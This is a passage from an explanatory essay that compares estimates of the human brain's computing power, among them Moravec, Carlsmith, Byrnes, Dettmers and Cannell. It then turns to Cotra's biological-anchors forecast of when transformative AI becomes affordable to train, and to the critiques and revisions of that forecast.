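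Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that vision gives them more data than any language model receives. A common estimate is that each eye sends the brain ten million bits a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes through both eyes. DeepSeek-V3's training text, at about four bytes per token, comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, less than half as much. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't account for most of the difference between the number of words children hear and the number language models are trained on.

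Another reply is that evolution did the missing training, and that a newborn resembles a pre-trained model that needs only a little further adjustment. There is good evidence that animals are born with some abilities. Foals can walk within hours of birth, and newborn babies prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces.

The size of the genome limits how much of the brain's wiring evolution can specify. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values and so holding two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. Much of that either has no known function or concerns the rest of the body. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, over 800 times as much. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome, so evolution can't have set the strength of each connection individually, as pre-training sets each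 weight in a network.

Children inherit more than DNA, as a defender of the evolutionary argument might point out. Conditions in the womb affect development, and the egg cell contains the machinery that reads the DNA. But yeast and people share much of that machinery, so it is unlikely to contain anything specific to language. Even if these other sources held nine times as much information as the DNA, the total would be under eight gigabytes.

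A more convincing defence is that a small amount of information can save an enormous amount of learning. In the parity problem with $k = 10$, 44 bits are enough to specify which of the 17 trillion sets is right. A hint that the examples are linear equations is also short, and it reduces the work to a million steps. The genome could contain hints of this kind, such as rules for wiring the brain, rules for changing connections, and drives that make a baby attend to voices. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find them. The genome is too small to hold a set of trained weights, but it could hold a method of learning that is much better than gradient descent on a transformer.

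If that is what evolution supplied, a program of less than a gigabyte can learn language from 100 million words, and current models need far more data than the minimum possible. The program's short length doesn't mean engineers will find it soon, since the ten hidden bits also have a short description and are still hard to find. Learning from fewer words also doesn't necessarily take less computation. A child who hears 100 million words over 13 years hears about one every two or three seconds while awake, and the child's brain is active the whole time.

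## How much computing does a human brain do?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. For decades it was the only available example of general intelligence, so researchers estimated from brains how much computing power general intelligence takes. Brains don't have a speed rating, so each estimate has to convert something biologists can measure, such as volume, nerve signals or energy, into computer operations. The result depends heavily on the conversion.

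The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the rest of the brain, and each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. By Moravec's reckoning, the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

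$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second},$$

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

That last multiplication is the weakest step. The retina lines more than half of the inside of the eyeball, an area of roughly 11 square centimetres, but Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square. With the larger area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 3 × 10¹². Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives a multiplier of about 1,000, and scaling by the number of connections would give a larger one, because neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have far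 more connections than most neurons in the retina.

Moravec checked the estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nothing else supports that fraction, though, and chess programs soon needed far less computing. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone, won a tournament against human players with results good enough for a world champion. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, which by Moravec's method would mean Kasparov was using about one part in 300,000 of his brain.

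### Imitating a machine and doing its job

Moravec also rated people as general-purpose calculators, and put them at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. Even that is too high, since Shukla, the record holder in mental multiplication, takes about 15.5 seconds for a single product. The same brain is therefore rated at 10¹⁴ instructions a second when the measure is the computing power a conventional machine needs to do the brain's work, and at less than 1 when the measure is how much of a conventional machine's work a person can do.

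In the same paper, Moravec remarked that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task. A factor of ten, or even the 500 between a processor and a video-encoding ASIC, is far too small to explain a gap of more than 10¹⁴. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) attributes the gap to evolution. People do sums with abilities that evolved for handling objects and for learning practical tasks from others. A few cogwheels can add better than a clerk because they do nothing else. A clerk adding up a column of figures has to ignore the feel of the chair, the noise down the hall and any family worries, and Moravec thinks the work is hard mainly because the clerk has to suppress so much other mental activity.

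Brains are therefore a terrible guide to how much computation arithmetic needs. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, Shukla's brain did the equivalent of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations for each product. An engineer who had never seen a calculator and assumed it must do everything a brain does while multiplying would overestimate the computation needed by a factor of about a million billion.

Anyone who estimates the computing needed for thought by working out the computing needed to simulate neurons may be making the same mistake. A reader's comment under AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of brain estimates, gives the example of the Zilog Z80, a 1970s microprocessor that completes fewer than a million instructions a second. A program that tracks the Z80's registers and memory can imitate it perfectly on a cheap chip from the early 2000s, using perhaps 10⁸ operations a second.

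Now suppose that nobody knew what a register was, and that engineers decided to simulate the Z80 atom by atom to be safe. The top hundredth of a millimetre of the chip contains roughly 10¹⁹ atoms. Simulations of atoms usually advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, and each atom might take 100 operations per step. One second of the chip's activity would then take

$$10^{19} \times 10^{15} \times 100 = 10^{36}\ \text{operations}.$$

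The result would be the same payroll or video game, but it would take 10²⁸ times as much computation. The theorems about universal machines guarantee that one computer can imitate another with little overhead, but only if it imitates the steps of the computation rather than the material that carries them out.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, makes a similar argument about a pocket calculator. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles, or simulate the thousands of transistors and wires in a calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. In December 2025 Byrnes added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced it perfectly needed a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, while programs that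 were good enough for playing the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Another program simulated old games transistor by transistor, and in 2011 the fastest PC available couldn't run it quickly enough to play the 1972 game *Pong*.

Much of the disagreement about the brain's computing power comes from different guesses about which of its details matter. Neuroscientists have to find this out, whereas engineers know which details of a console matter because other engineers designed it.

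### Counting spikes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough review of the evidence. Carlsmith wrote it for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. He estimates a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any mental task a person can, given the right software. This is easier to estimate than the minimum. Similarly, counting the bricks in a bridge shows how many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

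Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called an axon. The axon branches out to synapses, the connections with other neurons. At each synapse the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

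| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire far more often, up to about 200 times a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all its neurons to do so. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

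The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from treating a synapse like a weight in an artificial network, so that a spike just adds a number to the next neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher estimated that calculating this takes 40 FLOP.

The method also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed intervals. If each synapse were updated 1,000 times a second, the synapses alone would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update might take several FLOP.

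Working out when each neuron fires takes further computation. A simple model, which adds up the inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Some recent models are deep networks trained to predict a single neuron's behaviour, which take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. If every neuron needed that much, the total would be 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

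But a deep network that imitates a neuron may use more computation than the neuron's job requires. In a 2016 talk that Carlsmith cites, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a much simpler model of the cells that send the retina's output to the brain. The model takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.8 with the real cells' responses to a film. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the film had a correlation of only 0.85 to 0.9, so a more complex model had little room to improve on this one.

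Carlsmith stresses how little anyone knows about which details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 no simulation yet behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a microprocessor from the same era as the Z80. They could observe and change anything in the chip, and they found interesting patterns, but the methods gave no useful account of how the chip processes information.

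### Three other ways to measure a brain

Moravec's retina argument is an example of what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up to the whole brain. Eric Drexler did this with deep networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than the brain's basic capacity. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because it is hard to know whether a program does everything the piece of brain does, or whether the rest of the brain is similar.

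Landauer's principle sets an upper limit on how much computing a brain can do. Erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature, so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 10²² FLOP/s.

The real number is probably far lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, expects this method to give a substantial overestimate. A neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and Wolpert thinks it is far from the theoretical minimum. Some biological processes, such as protein assembly, come much closer to it.

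The remaining method is based on communication. AI Impacts estimates how fast signals cross the brain's connections, using a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links a machine can follow per second in a large network of points. The estimate for the brain is between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. The eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared performed roughly 500 FLOP/s for each link per second, so a brain with the same ratio would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to think the brain has the same ratio, because supercomputers do a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data they move, while a synapse does very little with each spike.

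Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

### From a gaming PC to 10⁴³

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and argues for the lower end. He thinks the evidence supports 10¹⁴ synapses much better than 10¹⁵, and that one FLOP per spike is plenty. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for simulating the brain's signals. He would then divide by another large factor, perhaps 100, because running the brain's learning methods directly on a chip should take less computation than simulating neurons, though he admits he has no real justification for the number. He therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very cautious upper limit.

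The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with one such card could run an AGI at human speed. The AGI had to match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science, but Byrnes assumed that researchers had spent about three years making it efficient after learning how to build it.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 terabytes, and the card has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes replied that a brain stores far less knowledge than its synapses could hold, and estimated 10 gigabytes at most, which the card can read from memory 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much doesn't fit on the card, and reading it once at the same speed would take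 a tenth of a second. Byrnes kept his conclusion because a brain probably uses only a small part of what it knows at any moment.

One commenter objected that a GPU reaches its rated speed only on dense matrices, while the brain's connections are sparse, so a GPU would waste most of its operations on zeros. The commenter thought a brain model on such hardware would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and about 100 of the GPUs to supply enough memory bandwidth. This is a good objection to simulating a brain on a gaming PC, but it has less force against Byrnes's proposal, which is to run a different program that does the same job.

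At the other extreme, Dettmers (2015) estimated 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten million times Byrnes's limit. The estimate is higher because Dettmers assumed that each neuron does more computation. A neuron receives its input through branching fibres called dendrites, and recent experiments had shown that dendrites can produce spikes before any signal reaches the cell body. Dettmers therefore treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type often used for images, which slides a grid of weights across its input. This comes to an average of over 12 billion FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 100 to a million in Carlsmith's range.

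Dettmers calls the figure a lower bound because it leaves out learning, changes in gene activity and much else. But doing a neuron's job could take less computation than this, because the total depends on the choice of algorithm. Dettmers mentions that simple numerical methods can reproduce the spread of electric charge through a neuron with very little computation, but chose convolution because a network can learn its weights that way.

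Nearly all of the estimated computing power also comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons and helps to coordinate movement. Dettmers argues that the cerebellum also contributes to abstract thinking. Yet a few people born without one have still learned to walk and talk, though late and with difficulty. If the estimate were right, they would be managing with a tiny fraction of a normal brain's computing power. Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals, which a chip wouldn't need to do.

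Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had a different aim in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They wanted to know what it would take to scan a particular person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The required speed depends on how much detail the copy has to include:

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | The combined activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
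| Spiking network | The spikes of every neuron and the strength of every synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in the parts of each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | The above, and the concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ |
| Protein complexes | The states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

Carlsmith and AI Impacts both report that participants in a workshop on the subject thought the right level was probably between the spiking network and the metabolome. Carlsmith considers the numbers very rough. The bottom row, like the atom-by-atom Z80 simulation, shows how much compute it takes to copy everything when nobody knows what to leave out.

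In 2000, Moravec described a trade-off like the one in the parity problem, between the computing power needed to run a program and the work needed to find it. His figure of 10¹⁴ assumes programs that each do the job of a few hundred neurons. Simulating every neuron would take more computing power, maybe a lot more, but with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, nobody would have to discover how the brain works. Programs that reproduce larger pieces of the brain's function could run on less, but Moravec thought finding them might take lifetimes of work by geniuses.

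### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that evolution has already made brains about as efficient as physics allows. If he is right, there may be little room for a more efficient way to think.

A synapse roughly multiplies a signal by a weight. Doing this with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 electric charges, because their random errors have to average out. At the lowest useful energy per charge, about 0.1 electronvolts, one multiplication takes around 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. With 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses every second, that comes to 0.16 watts. Cannell puts the minimum for sending signals through the brain's wiring at up to another watt. He takes the brain's actual power as about 10 watts, which is within about a factor of ten of the limit for an object of its size. A GPU with a similar number of operations per second uses about 30 times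 as much power as the brain.

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. But speeding up a brain would raise its power use in proportion. A brain running at megahertz speeds would need 10 kilowatts. At gigahertz speeds it would need 10 megawatts and be hotter than the surface of the sun.

Brains also avoid the main bottleneck of modern chips, which is fetching weights from memory, because a synapse stores a weight and multiplies by it in the same place. Cannell calculated that a GPU from 2021 had enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 GPUs would be needed to store the weights of one brain, and they could then run about 1,000 copies of the same network at once, each at the speed of a brain. At one byte per synapse, about 350 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes each, would provide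 enough memory.

Some of the physics is open to dispute. Cannell estimates that sending a bit along a wire takes at least 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre. Equipment for 10-gigabit Ethernet uses a few watts at each end to send 10 billion bits a second each way through 100 metres of copper cable, or 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The cable is far thicker than an axon, but it shows that Cannell's minimum doesn't apply to all wires. Wolpert's view that axons are nowhere near the theoretical limit also conflicts with Cannell's, though the two are partly measuring different things. Cannell takes the length and layout of the brain's wiring as given, while Wolpert compares the energy an axon uses with the minimum for handling one bit.

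A more basic objection is that efficient hardware can run a wasteful algorithm. Cannell sets aside the efficiency of the brain's software. Even if every synapse in Shukla's head works close to the physical limit, his brain still used about 310 joules for each product, at 20 watts. The ARM A-15 phone processor uses about 250 picojoules for a whole instruction, so his brain used about a trillion times as much energy.

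The natural reply is that evolution selected people for seeing, moving and dealing with one another, not for long multiplication. Dettmers argues that natural selection must have optimised the brain heavily because the brain takes so much food to run. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, likewise expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its capacity. This is plausible for vision but less so for mathematics, programming and science, which are too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to them much.

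Evolution also had to work with neurons. A chip can carry out a million sequential steps in about a millisecond. A chain of neurons firing 1,000 times a second would need more than a quarter of an hour, so no animal could use such a method to catch a ball or recognise a face. Brains had to rely on methods that do many simple things at once. A computer can use both these parallel methods and long sequential ones, some of which may do the same job with far fewer operations.

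Even so, engineers may not find a method that needs less computing power. Byrnes listed ways his own estimate could be too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more computing power.

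## How were brain estimates turned into forecasts of the compute for general intelligence?

The brain estimates give the FLOP/s needed to run a mind. Forecasting when somebody could build one also requires the total FLOP needed to train it and some idea of when anyone could afford that much compute. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated the training total and used it to calculate a date. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and took the brain's FLOP/s from the review Carlsmith had written for it.

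"TAI" stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from around 3% a year to around 30%. She thought such a system would have to take over a wide range of jobs or speed up research enormously, and would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Her definition is therefore close to general intelligence in the sense of doing most intellectual work.

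Cotra estimated how much compute a developer would need with 2020 algorithms, and dealt with later improvements separately. Nobody knew how to calculate this directly, so she used six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might be similar to the answer.

### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a model takes about as much computation as a brain does while a child grows into a capable adult. Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for growing up:

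$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra didn't believe that 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took, would be enough, so she multiplied it by about 1,000. One reason was that the models of 2020 needed far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She also cited a comparison by Paul Christiano, which found that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She then lowered the probability of any total below 10²⁷ FLOP, because if so little were enough, some company would probably have built general intelligence already. These changes raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

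The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the average animal to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons do perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years, that gives

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

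Even today, all human brains together do slightly less computation than the worms on these figures.

Three more anchors start with a neural network about as powerful as a brain and ask how much training it would need. Cotra assumed that the finished network would use 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times as much as the brain, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Her formula for training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times KP^{\alpha}.$$

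$F$ is the compute per second of the model's experience, and $P$ is the number of parameters. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, with $\alpha$ around 0.8. $H$ is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether one version of the model does better than another. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company.

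One of Cotra's examples is a network that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She supposed that it would need 10¹¹ FLOP/s, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and an hour of play per example. With $K$ = 1,700, the total is

$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second, the same network would have cost about $56,000.

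The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, so she made a separate anchor for each of three ranges, centred on 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year. She argued that the ability to learn new skills might need a long horizon because evolution selected for it over whole generations. But a shorter horizon might be enough if people rewarded good intermediate steps, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones.

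The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. It sets $P$ to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, and the average horizon to about five years. The reasoning is that evolution searched for short genomes that produce large brains, a much smaller search than looking for the brains directly.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Probability |
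|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain for 32 years, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
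| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. The medians come from a simulation that draws each input from a range. Multiplying the central values in the formula instead gives up to about 20 times as much.

### Where specialisation enters

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a brain does after birth, but evolution has already adapted a newborn's brain to its tasks. Cotra listed inborn knowledge of faces, language and simple physics among her reasons for the thousandfold increase, but did not quantify its effect. Her genome anchor relies much more on specialisation, because it replaces 3 × 10¹⁴ separately trained weights with a few hundred megabytes of instructions. She doubted that researchers could soon find such a design. Cutting the number of parameters that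 much would be a large step towards ordinary programming, and would require a much better understanding of how intelligence works.

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers' designs save no compute compared with a search that starts from a few randomly connected cells. Cotra considered this pessimistic, since engineers could use smaller populations and clearer tests of ability than nature did. The neural-network anchors use a single factor of ten to account for every difference in efficiency between a designed network and a brain.

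That factor is the same for every task. A brain uses some of its 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for balance, vision and muscle control, which a system for mathematics may not need. The anchors also don't subtract the compute for work that a model can pass to ordinary software, such as arithmetic.

Cotra also assumed that one training run produces one model that does everything. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of her report on his blog Astral Codex Ten, she considered this a useful simplification but thought it more likely that many interacting systems would transform the economy together. A collection of specialised models might need less training in total, or more if each had to relearn the same basic knowledge.

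In these forecasts, specialised chips affect only the price of a FLOP. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's forecast that designing chips for deep learning would bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. A factor of three would come from spending less on moving data, and a factor of two from using 8-bit numbers. By 2020 developers had already made the larger gain of switching from CPUs to GPUs.

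### From a requirement to a date

Transformative AI becomes affordable when

$$\text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \ge \text{training compute required}.$$

Cotra expected cheaper compute, higher spending and better algorithms to make general intelligence more feasible to train over time. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and she expected this amount to double every 2.5 years. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and that spending would then keep growing until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had each cost a larger share of American GDP. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

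The model also limited the total gain from better algorithms, from a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor to 100,000 for evolution. For the medium-horizon anchor, the compute required halves every two years but falls by at most a factor of about 1,000. A simplified version of the calculation for that anchor, with an American GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 growing by 3% a year, looks like this:

| Year | Required (FLOP) | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable (FLOP) |
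|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | $5 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10³¹ |

On these assumptions, the largest affordable training run passes the compute requirement shortly before 2045. By then, gains from better algorithms have stopped growing and the 1% cap limits spending, so further progress depends mostly on cheaper chips. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors give earlier dates, while the long-horizon and evolution anchors may not become affordable this century.

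Combining all six gave a 10% chance that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median estimate for its arrival was 2050, which she revised to 2040 in 2022.

### Does a designed system need what nature used?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, rejected the method in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that evolution, brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one consumes doesn't show how much another needs. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by working out when computers would use 20 watts. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as aeroplanes became possible through better design rather than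 more money.

In his 2022 review, Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The moon already does, so the scientist predicts that ships will too once they are as large as the moon. But the moon's size isn't what lets it travel through space. Similarly, even two machines that do the same job can need very different amounts of computation, as Deep Blue and Pocket Fritz did.

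Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mostly criticised assumptions the report doesn't make. The neural-network anchors, for example, don't assume that a computer will copy the brain's methods. They use the brain only to estimate the size of the network, and use measurements of artificial networks to estimate how much training it needs.

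That reply narrows the disagreement to how the size of a brain relates to the size of a network that can do the same work. The evidence for this link is thin and comes mainly from Christiano's comparison of natural and artificial designs, in which human-made machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. In a later discussion that Yudkowsky started, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a defender of the report said that this style of reasoning had roughly worked in a few cases where the answer was known. But the defender conceded that the claim that the gap is similar in every field rested on an eight-page document, and wanted more examples, exact rules for choosing what to compare, and a check that the gap had been similar in 1950 or 2000.

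The gains from specialised chips vary widely from task to task, which is another reason for doubt. The gap between designed and evolved systems may vary just as much. They may be comparable in vision but as far apart in arithmetic as a pocket calculator and a person.

### Evolution as an upper limit

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends it as a way to set limits on the date. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a developer who could repeat the whole process on a computer would probably succeed too, even if the process was wasteful.

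The evolution anchor is incomplete as an upper limit, though, because it counts only the computation done by neurons. Nuño Sempere pointed out that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the environment, since the animals with those neurons moved around, ate one another and responded to the weather.

How much compute simulating the environment would add depends on the detail required. The anchor includes 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the neurons alive at one time. Using the same amount again for the environment would provide about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every ten-by-ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, enough to run a fairly detailed video game. However, it would provide only 10⁴ FLOP/s for each worm, too little to simulate much of the worm's surroundings. If intelligence could only evolve in a world with realistic chemistry, the compute needed might be many orders of magnitude above 10⁴¹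 FLOP. But a much simpler world might be enough, in which case leaving out the environment would hardly affect the estimate.

Ahuja and Schmidt meant to extend Sempere's criticism in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, but found it hard to make progress. Their draft instead proposes a limit based on the energy the Earth has received from the sun, converted to FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or body. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. It is hard to see how they got so low a figure. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for every 20 watts, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds would be around 10⁴⁷ FLOP, which is too high a limit to help set a date.

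Cotra gave the evolution anchor a probability of only 10%, so raising its compute estimate would make little difference to her median. A higher estimate would matter more to anyone who relies on the anchor as proof that some affordable amount of compute must be enough for general intelligence.

### The inputs that mattered most

Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the compute requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent relatively little time on chip prices, spending and algorithms. Cotra herself said that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and that her chip-price forecasts were the most likely to contain mistakes that an expert could spot.

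Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model, though complex, depended mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades. If it does, almost any amount of compute eventually becomes affordable, including the amount needed to rerun evolution. He also pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper about image recognition.

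In 2022 Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the limit on spending by a factor of ten, and assumed slower progress in chips but faster progress in algorithms. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of them cancelled out.

Other people's forecasts moved the median much further. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, forecast three quantities close to Cotra's inputs, with 31 or 32 of them answering on each. Hadshar reports that putting their answers into Cotra's model, without changing the anchors, gave a median of about 2090. The date was this late mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but spending on a single run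 had already passed that in 2023.

So the date could move by decades even if everyone accepted the same anchors. Cotra's model also used single values, not ranges, for how fast chip prices and algorithms would improve. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that this made the forecast overconfident, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected.

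### What the first six years showed

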